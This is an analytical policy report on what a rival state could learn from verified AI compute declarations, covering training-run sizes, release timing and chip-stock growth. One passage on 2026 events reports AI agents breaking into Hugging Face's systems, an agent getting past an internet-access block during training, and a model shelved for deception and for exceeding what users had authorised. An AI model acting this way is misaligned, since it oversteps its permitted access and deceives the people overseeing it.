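The training ceiling assumes that the state puts every chip into one run, but companies divide their chips among many uses. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most research compute goes to work other than the final run that produces a released model, such as experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%.

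If half of a company's compute goes to research and between 10% and 23% of that half goes to final runs, the final runs take about 5–11% of the company's compute. If the specimen's stock stayed at a million H100e all year, it would supply 365 million chip-days, and the declared run would use 18 million, or about 5%. A rival that knew these ratios would conclude that the declaration fits an ordinary commercial pattern. The ratios are uncertain because they come from three companies and measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

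A country's AI compute is also divided among many owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform a total of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, many times more than any known training run used. But they doubted that the chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of Chinese developers shared them, many of the chips were being used for inference, and large clusters of them had performed poorly.

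To reach the capability ceiling set by its total compute, a government would have to take chips away from companies and their customers and stop most other research. Some governments could do that in an emergency, but they would lose a lot of revenue and many of the experiments that make later models better. A rival can use the ceiling as the worst case it might face, but it is a bad guide to what the state will do in an ordinary year.

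### When a smaller run makes a better model

Over the past decade, training with more compute and more data has regularly produced more capable models, but a rival cannot determine a model's capability exactly from the FLOP used to train it. OpenAI, for example, probably made a better model with a smaller run.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 early in 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. This is an outside inference, because OpenAI has not published the figures.

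The explanation is post-training. Until around September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training, and the new methods could match its performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the test.

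OpenAI could in principle have built a still better model by applying the new post-training methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time and of compute for experiments. Post-training methods need a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, with Anthropic's models beating its own at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

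A rival with verified records of OpenAI's largest runs would have seen the final training run shrink from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and might have concluded that the company was losing ground, even though its total research compute was growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. In this case, total compute would have been a better guide to the company's position than the size of the final run.

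Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use post-training at scale. Astra seems to confirm this, since its estimated compute of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP is more than ten times Epoch AI's rough figure for GPT-4.5. So the older relationship between compute and quality still holds, but for about a year it would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from their models' scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI did not use the method on reasoning models, because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute. Compute and test scores therefore track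 each other fairly well among models built by similar methods, but a rival trying to predict another state's next model can't be sure that the methods will be similar.

Suppose the state in the specimen has found an unpublished method that saves as much compute as the reasoning methods did. Its 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then do what 2.7 × 10²⁸ did before. A rival that knew the exact chip total but not the method would underestimate the state's effective compute by a factor of ten.

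### Learning from a rival's models

A state can also save compute by copying. Finding out what works takes most of a leading developer's research compute, and a follower can skip some of it. According to Denain and Wu, methods spread through publications and rumours, and a follower can study how a rival's model behaves or train its own model on the rival's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation.

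If copying saved a lot of compute, followers should use less of their research compute for experiments and a larger share for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, though it would fall to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. OpenAI's figures imply a follower that could copy everything and run no experiments would need about a tenth of the leader's research compute, but real followers would save less.

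A state that can't train a strong model may be able to download one, because developers of open models publish the trained weights for anyone to run. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available within a year, in open models small enough to run on a personal computer. On that estimate, a state with very few chips could use a model less than a year behind the frontier, as long as someone kept publishing them, but it could run far fewer copies than a state with many chips. An agreement that discouraged open release would widen the gap in quality, though the state would keep any model it had already downloaded.

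### What an exact total leaves open

Suppose a rival learns only that the state has exactly a million H100e. The state's largest run over the next 90 days might use 200,000 of them at 15% of top speed, or all of them at 50%. The first gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second 3.9 × 10²⁷, about 17 times as much. If the state's methods could also be anywhere from ordinary to ten times as efficient, the high end becomes about 170 times the low end in effective compute. Both ends are unlikely, and other evidence would narrow the range, but the total alone doesn't rule out either.

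Verification would remove a much smaller uncertainty. Epoch AI's high estimates of the five leading American developers' compute at the end of 2025 are about 1.3 to 2.7 times its low estimates. An exact figure would help a rival only a little in predicting how capable the state's best model is. The rival can learn more about models the state has already released by testing them.

A low total is more informative than a high one. At 35% of top speed, a state with 20,000 H100e would need about four and a half years to do 10²⁷ FLOP, and by then the frontier would be far beyond that scale. A rival that verified this total could be fairly confident that the state wouldn't soon train a frontier model by current methods, unless it was renting chips abroad or hiding some. With 100,000 H100e, the same run would be slow but possible, taking about 11 months. Above a few hundred thousand, the total hardly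 limits the size of a single run at present.

A country's total compute limits how much AI work it can do more than it limits the quality of its best model. Every running copy of a model needs chip time, which efficiency gains reduce but no published method eliminates. RAND's commentary compares chips to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units. Similarly, a smaller stock of chips limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

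This could change if runs keep growing. According to the commentary, export controls might eventually limit China's best models too, because training runs have gone from using two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from Astra's size to the specimen's whole ceiling in about seven months, and a state whose compute stock did not grow would then fall behind on the best model as well.

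Compute also affects quality indirectly, because better methods come from experiments and a state with fewer chips can run fewer of them. The best results now also depend partly on inference. According to Infobae, Astra tackles hard tasks with a main agent that proposes an approach and directs several others to test alternatives in parallel. A state with five times the chips could give each hard problem five times as many agents and might get better answers from the same model.

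## Training-run schedules, timelines and priorities

A state's total compute limits what it could build but doesn't show when it will build it. A rival would get dates from declarations of large training runs. To forecast when a new model will be ready, the rival also has to know which stage of development a run belongs to, because a developer still has a lot of work to do after the most compute-intensive stage.

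### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to run it as one long job in one place. OpenAI trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A rival can learn more from a declaration about pretraining than about any later stage. The chips and the length of the run give the FLOP, and the site points to the owner and to how far the run could grow. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips to a run in progress. Site 2 in the specimen has 50,000 H100e outside the declared run. If the developer added them on day 45, the run would use 12.5% more compute than the state had declared.

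The schedule for reinforcement learning is harder for a rival to work out. Generating the model's attempts at tasks is a kind of inference, so the developer can spread that part over several sites with slower connections. The developer can also stop whenever the model is good enough, so a planned length is less reliable. If the state declares only pretraining, a rival learns roughly when reinforcement learning on the new model could start, but not how long it will take.

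Testing a model takes few chips and would leave little trace in a record of large runs, but an agreement could reveal when it happens. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test whether a new model can help with weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. Verifiers of such a rule would learn when testing began, and a rival that saw their records could estimate the release date more precisely than it could from the training run.

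Release often comes after months of use inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, notes that OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Companies can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying subscribers within days. It kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

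### Dating the declared run

The declared run, about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of top speed, ends on 30 May. To estimate the release date, a rival would add the time between the end of training and release, for which there is little recent data.

In late March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, about a month later, and *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Greg Brockman confirmed GPT-5.5 was Spud. One participant argued that OpenAI would have had to rush the later training and testing to an unprecedented degree to release the model within a month. Pretraining may therefore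 have ended some time before the press heard about it.

There are only outside estimates of Astra's training timeline. *GPT 6*, a page on an independent site that tracks AI models, puts the end of pretraining in about July 2026, one to two months before the release.

| Precedent | Gap before release | Release date for the specimen's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | About one month | End of June |
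| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | One to two months (estimate) | July or early August |
| GPT-4 (2023) | At least six months | End of November or later |

The first two gaps start at the end of pretraining, so they include the reinforcement learning that followed. If the declared 90 days already covered some of that, the model could appear before the end of June. If the state's developers test more cautiously than OpenAI did in the spring, the release could come much later. The rival therefore knows almost to the day when the run ends, but can only place the release within a window of at least five months. Most of that uncertainty comes from work the state hasn't declared.

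The declaration would still improve on guesswork. *GPT 6* estimates that Astra's pretraining lasted from about January to about July, while Infobae reported 90 to 120 days of training. The two figures may cover different stages, but a rival can't tell. With a declaration, it would know the start and planned length from the first day. In the specimen, that gives it four months' notice of the earliest likely release.

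Even a start date with no length attached would be useful, because very long runs don't pay. A developer with a fixed deadline can start now, or wait for better methods and chips and have less time left to use them. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year and that the computing a given sum buys grows by a factor of 1.35, which together make about 4.05. If the developer waits w years and must finish by year D, the useful work it gets done is proportional to

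(D − w) × 4.05^w

This is greatest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A rival that knew only the 1 March start could guess that pretraining would end by late November. The estimate assumes that the developer wants the best model for its money, and a government in a hurry might behave differently.

### What a fifth of the stock suggests

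The declared run uses 20% of the state's million H100e while it lasts. A rival would need other figures as well to judge from this share how much the state cares about building a leading model.

Over a whole year, the run takes only about 5% of the stock's chip-days, within the ordinary commercial range of 5–11%. Four such runs back to back would take 20%, about twice the top of that range. A rival that saw this could reasonably suspect that the state was putting training ahead of everything else, or that somebody was directing the companies to do so.

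The national share also doesn't show who owns the chips. If one company owns Site 2 and nothing else, it has put 80% of its chips into a single run, which is a huge risk for the company even though the country has committed only a fifth of its stock. If one company owns all four sites, the same run is a fairly ordinary project. The declaration looks the same in both cases unless it names the owner, but the two cases support different conclusions about the government, which may have had no part in either decision.

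The declaration also doesn't show what the run is for. A run of 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a general language model, a video model like MiniMax's, or a military model. Some computing also goes to making models safer. PC Gamer reports that a large part of Astra's computing apparently went to "safety and alignment", meaning work to make the model behave as its developers intend.

The other 80% of the stock is even less clear. Site 1 declares no large run, but declarations cover only runs above some threshold, so the site could be serving customers or doing training runs below the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, Site 1 could complete 13 runs just below it in 90 days at 35% of top speed without declaring any. The rival would need the chip-use register to rule that out.

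### What a series of declarations adds

A rival that collected declarations for several years could compare them. The runs below are invented. They are the declared run from the specimen, which is assumed here to have gone wrong, and two earlier runs.

| Start | Chips (H100e) | Planned length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March last year | 80,000 | 90 days | Finished on time |
| 1 September last year | 120,000 | 90 days | Finished on time |
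| 1 March this year | 200,000 | 90 days | Stopped after 30 days |
| 15 April this year | 200,000 | 90 days | Under way |

The first run used 20% of the state's stock, which was then 400,000 H100e, and this year's used 20% of a stock of a million. The state's runs therefore grew two and a half times in a year, while their share of its compute stayed the same. From a single declaration, the rival would have learned that a run was large but not whether it was a new priority.

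The spacing suggests a new large run every six months, though two intervals are weak evidence of a pattern. If the pattern held, the rival could expect another run around September and start preparing before the state declared anything. A saboteur could use the same dates to time an attack. Daley warns that even bare compliance reports could expose how often a laboratory runs experiments. That warning applies here too, because a report that only mentions that a run took place is enough to reveal the pattern.

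The third and fourth rows show a setback. The stopped run had used 6 million chip-days. The new one is due to end on 14 July, 45 days later than the original, so the earliest likely release moves from the end of June to mid-August. The new run is planned for a full 90 days, which suggests that the developer started over. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and a 60-day plan would have suggested that the run had resumed from a saved copy. The rival still wouldn't know why the first run stopped, because a software fault, bad data, a power shortage or a decision to move the chips to urgent military work could each produce the same two rows.

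Regular records of how a state divides its chips would reveal more than records of its training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report the share of their internal inference that goes to models they use internally, averaged over a month. A shift of chips and staff towards internal use can indicate how fast a company is automating its own research. They acknowledge that details of compute allocation could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release, and that news of a large shift might push competitors to speed up. To limit these risks, they suggest high-level summaries, delayed publication, and confidential reports to regulators or outside parties. Confidential reporting is harder to arrange between rival governments than between a company and its own regulator.

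If the specimen state cut its customers' share of computing from 50% to 40% over 90 days, it would free 9 million chip-days, enough for half the declared run. A rival could easily misread this as a shift into research when the chips were going to another product. OpenAI may have made that kind of shift when it closed Sora, its video app, in the spring of 2026. Parekh's *OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics*, citing The Information, quotes a memo telling staff that the closure would free computing "to run Spud". That could mean serving Spud to customers, in which case OpenAI was moving chips from one product to another.

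### How forecasts would have fared in 2026

OpenAI's training in the summer and autumn of 2026 gives a rough test of what a rival could learn from declarations, because the company disclosed several of its stops and starts. No treaty required these disclosures, but a rival reading treaty declarations would have seen the same kind of events.

In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting what models in its research clusters could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would also slow development of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of cyber ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused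 reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A declaration listing chips and dates needn't include which model each training run is for, and without that information a rival could misjudge a release date. OpenAI's largest planned run missed its start date, which would probably have led a rival to expect the next model to be late. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the held run was for future versions of the model. The rival would have been partly right, because OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, but the length of the hold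 on that run gave no guide to Astra's date.

Outsiders also got the dates wrong. *GPT 6* lists a pause in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August, which seems to merge the two-week pause with the longer hold on the largest run. OpenAI said on 18 August that the two-week pause was over. A verified record would have corrected this mistake.

The next stop was much quicker. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool-using inference with its most powerful models until it had better safeguards. In a chip log, this would have looked much like a technical breakdown followed by a long repair.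 A rival that mistook it for one might have judged OpenAI's engineers less competent than they were, or thought it had a chance to catch up.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Anyone who had predicted its release date by adding a month or two to the end of its training would have been wrong. OpenAI could still have learned from the model or used it to help train another.

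Other developers might hold models back for their own advantage. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a developer would train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models it sold. These are expectations from a small group, but OpenAI has already used other models to help supervise Astra's training.

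The end of a training run may matter more to a rival government than the model's public release. If the run succeeds, the other state's engineers and agencies could start using a strong new model at around that time. A rival that waits for the public release to measure a new capability could be months late, and it could wait indefinitely if the model is never released.

### Smaller runs and longer reasoning

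There are good reasons to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that progress comes from large runs. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, probably with a smaller run. Developers also improve models in small steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes this as part of a move to continuous updates. A developer can build several releases on one pretrained model, so a rival counting large runs would miss most of them. A model can also solve harder problems without new training by reasoning for longer or working as many agents in parallel. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

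Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both need chips, so a rival watching all the chip-days would see the computing used for both. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was big enough for the company to plan, hold and restart as a single project, so an agreement could require states to declare runs like it. Longer reasoning takes chip time for every problem, which would show up in any honest account of how heavily a state's chips were used.

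The verified data reveal less about what the chips are doing. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses the same 200,000 H100e for the same 90 days as the specimen's pretraining run, but averages only 10% of the chips' top speed. It performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, against 5.4 × 10²⁶ for the pretraining run. Under a reporting threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the state would have to declare only the pretraining run, although both occupied the same chips for the same time. A threshold in chip-days would treat the two runs alike, but it would also cover ordinary services to customers, which can occupy more chips than either run.

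Scher and Thiergart designed their checks around pretraining and accept that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference. One of their more promising methods would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could still run inference but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. A rival could then be fairly sure that those chips weren't pretraining a large model. The rival would know much less about reasoning or reinforcement learning, because each group could run long chains of reasoning at full speed and generate attempts at tasks for a model that the state was updating elsewhere.

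Inference compute can also rise because of safety monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If a state required all its developers to do such monitoring, its inference compute would rise with no gain in capability, and a rival that saw only the totals might think the state was using its models more.

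## Growth rates and what they say about intentions

The specimen's stock rose from 400,000 to 1,000,000 H100e in a year, and a rival would want to know why. A chip count measures what a state could do, but not what it plans to do. The rival would fear a dash, meaning a government-led effort to get so far ahead in AI that other states would have to give way.

### Signals and evidence

Rivals discount peaceful announcements because an aggressive state would make them too. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state says or does to convey a message, true or false. An index is evidence that observers trust because the state could hardly fake it.

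A signal becomes more believable if it is expensive to send. James Fearon described two kinds of expense in 1997, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes his definitions and adds two more:

- Sunk costs are paid at the start and can't be recovered, like most of the cost of mobilising troops.
- Tied-hands costs fall due only if the state backs down, like the embarrassment of abandoning a public threat.
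- Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, like the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state can offset them by doing what it said it would.

Quek tested all four in experiments. Each made a message more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

An expensive action reveals a state's intentions only if a state with different intentions would not pay for it. Buying chips doesn't meet this condition because the owner can earn the money back by selling computing, so the purchase makes sense for both a government racing to lead in AI and an ordinary cloud company. A verified growth rate is therefore weak evidence of intention. It is good evidence of capability, though a state could still understate its capability by hiding chips.

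To reassure its rival, a state would have to do something that would set back a state planning a dash. It could commit most of its chips to foreign customers under long contracts with heavy penalties for breaking them. It could also adopt the arrangement Scher and Thiergart describe, in which small groups of chips can serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model together. A commercial operator would lose fairly little by either step, but a government planning a dash would give up the chips it needed.

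### An ordinary rate of growth

The specimen's stock grew 2.5 times in a year, so it doubled in

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

Rapid growth in computing power is normal for the AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It finds that computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a site's electrical power has doubled every ten months.

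| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen's compute stock | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Compute sold worldwide per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| World compute stock, 2025 | 3 times | 7 to 8 months |
| Compute at the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power at the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |

If a state's AI compute grew 2.5-fold while the world's stock tripled, the state's share would fall by a sixth. A rival that looked only at the state's own figures would see a surge and miss that the state had fallen behind.

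The specimen covers a national stock, so the two site rows are a looser comparison. They show how fast companies can concentrate chips in one place. They also rest on few data points. Epoch AI fitted the compute trend to ten past records, several of them set at the same sites. When it varied the data to allow for errors, most estimates of annual growth fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times. Power has grown more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

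The pace isn't new either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019.

The state's added 600,000 H100e also look less alarming beside current production. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of those chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom alone would deliver the specimen's whole increase in under a month.

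A rival could still find a more worrying growth rate. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which H100e leaves out. If the two governments hadn't agreed on a measure beforehand, each could pick the one that suited its case.

### How far growth should move a belief

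Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. Suppose the rival starts with a 20% belief that the state is preparing a dash. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rival multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the state is preparing a dash than if it isn't. Growth that is twice as likely under a dash gives

0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 33%

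The rival should still think that a dash is less likely than not.

The ratio of 2 is invented, but there is a limit to how high it could be. If 20 of 100 states in the specimen's position are preparing a dash, and all 20 grow at least this fast along with half of the other 80, then 60 states show the growth and one in three of them is preparing a dash. The ratio can exceed 2 only if fewer than half of the ordinary states grow this fast. Half may be too low a guess, since the world's stock is growing at about the same rate. If three-quarters of the ordinary states grew this fast, the belief that the specimen is preparing a dash would rise only from 20% to 25%.

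Now suppose the rival learns that the government has taken control of chips that companies used to run. Perhaps 12 of the 20 dashing states would do this, as would 8 of the 80 ordinary ones, for reasons such as a national research programme. A dashing state is then six times as likely to do it as an ordinary one. Of the 20 states that did it, 12 would be dashing, so the rival's belief that the government is dashing rises to 60%.

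The starting belief matters as much as the evidence.

| Belief before | After growth twice as likely under a dash | After a fact six times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% |

Two analysts who trusted the same declaration could therefore still disagree about what the state intended. Verification would settle whether the stock grew, but that may not be the subject of their dispute.

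Multiplying both ratios would raise a 20% belief to 75%, but this is valid only if the two facts are independent given the state's intention. They may not be, because a government with a new research programme might take over some chips and buy more at the same time. A rival that counted both facts in full would then overreact.

Analysts also have no record of past AI dashes from which to estimate these ratios. Doing the calculation still requires them to state how often an ordinary state would do the same thing, a step that is easy to forget when the evidence looks alarming.

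### Customers and suppliers

Commercial demand can produce much faster growth than the specimen's. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Buyers wanted Nvidia's new H100 and needed no government direction to buy it.

Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. In June it projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

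Companies often borrow or raise money to build ahead of expected sales, so spending more than they take in doesn't by itself show that a government is backing them. A rival can learn more by checking whether their revenue grows along with their chips. If it does, commercial demand is probably enough to explain the buildup.

Even so, commercial growth doesn't make a state harmless. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different incentives from their home governments. A national growth rate may therefore reflect the plans of a few companies, which the government could later change. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose AI models make it easier to convert civilian systems to military use, which makes it harder to tell what another state intends. A rival might accept that customers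 paid for every chip and still worry about how the government would use them in a crisis.

A chip shortage can also hide intentions, because a state whose compute grows slowly may want a dash but be unable to buy or make enough chips. China is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, which amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Nvidia will make.

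High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside a chip's processor, is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so use foreign stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's output could then fall in 2027 even if the Chinese government wanted more chips.

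Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030. Output would then grow about 3.5 to 4.2 times a year, faster than the specimen's, mainly because of factories that China had begun planning years earlier. By 2028 the memory shortage should be easing, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will start to matter more. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028.

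A rival's own policy can also change the growth rate. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calculated in December 2025 that if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. Washington would then see a jump in China's stock that its own decision had caused.

States can also hold growth down on purpose. McGuire, who argues for keeping export controls, thinks China's refusal to import Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because its companies were desperately short of chips. Beijing may also have wanted to keep the home market for Huawei. Under either explanation, the refusal was not a sign of weak demand.

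### Germany's battleships in 1909

Britain faced a similar problem before the First World War, when it tried to infer Germany's intentions from German shipbuilding. The two-power standard required the Royal Navy to outnumber the next two navies combined in modern battleships and battle cruisers. Germany built to the timetable published in its Fleet Laws, and the British expected it to have no more than 13 such ships by the spring of 1912.

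In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran Britain's navy, heard that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of the timetable. In November, shipbuilders were gathering materials for ships they weren't due to begin until April. The British estimate of Germany's future fleet rose to 17 ships, and possibly 21, compared with 18 for Britain. The public demanded eight new battleships, four times the previous year's order, and after months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large building programme.

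Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, shows that the Admiralty did have reports of early orders, though some historians have treated the scare as an invention to win money for the navy. The Admiralty had also spent several years studying what German industry could build. Captain Reginald Allenby, the British naval attaché in Berlin, estimated that Germany could deliver ten battleships within five years. In 1906 his successor, Philip Dumas, thought that German yards working at full capacity could build nine of the largest battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months, along with many smaller ships.

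These figures caused little alarm in London. A battleship's heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than its hull, so a country with plenty of shipyards could still be short of finished ships. The British therefore turned their attention to Krupp, which made most of the German navy's heavy guns, much as analysts now watch Huawei's supply of memory chips.

Krupp often let foreign officers tour its works, perhaps to win orders. Dumas visited in September 1906 and reported that the company denied any special expansion, although he could see new building everywhere. In Jervis's terms, Krupp's denial was a signal and the building work was an index. But the building work showed only that Krupp could make more guns, and some of those might have been for foreign buyers.

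Seligmann argues that the growth in capacity was necessary for the panic but not enough to start it, and that the early orders triggered it. This fits Bayes' rule, because many growing industrial powers would have enlarged their shipyards, but a government that meant to keep to its published timetable had less reason to order ships early and in secret.

Even this stronger evidence misled the British. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* notes, in summarising Seligmann's findings, that Germany did order ships early. The Admiralty took this to mean that the ships would be finished early, but the historians Michael Balfour and Paul Kennedy point out that no German acceleration took place. A government can order early for other reasons, such as keeping a shipyard's workers employed. The Admiralty's suspicion was reasonable but wrong, and it was part of the reason Britain paid for a much larger navy.

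The two governments later discussed exchanging information about their shipbuilding but never agreed on a scheme. Regular visits to the ships under construction might have corrected the British mistake, because an early order matters only if the ship gets built faster. The equivalent for AI would be checking whether newly bought chips are running or still in boxes.

### When a change in growth is informative

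Germany's early orders alarmed Britain because they departed from a published timetable. An AI agreement could create a similar baseline by having each state declare its planned stock a year ahead. If the specimen state declared a plan for 2 million H100e and reached 3 million, the rival could ask about the extra million, which is a more specific question than why the stock grew. A state planning a dash could declare an inflated plan and keep to it, but the rival would at least see the plan a year early.

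If the state hasn't declared a plan, the rival can compare the state's growth with the rest of the world's. If growth slows everywhere at once, the cause is probably shared. Epoch AI sees some signs that global growth has slowed since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

The size of the largest site can grow unevenly even when nobody changes their plans. Epoch AI expects no site to be much bigger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100e, until the second half of 2027. It then projects that the largest site will reach 2 million at the start of October and 3.5 million by mid-November. A rival comparing annual declarations would see growth stop for a year and then jump, although companies had started most of these projects long before.

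Because of delays like this, growth reflects past decisions. Epoch AI says that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a jump in this year's stock may reflect a choice made a year or more ago, perhaps by a different government. A recent change in intentions is more likely to show up in things a government can alter quickly, such as who controls the chips or whether foreign customers keep their access.

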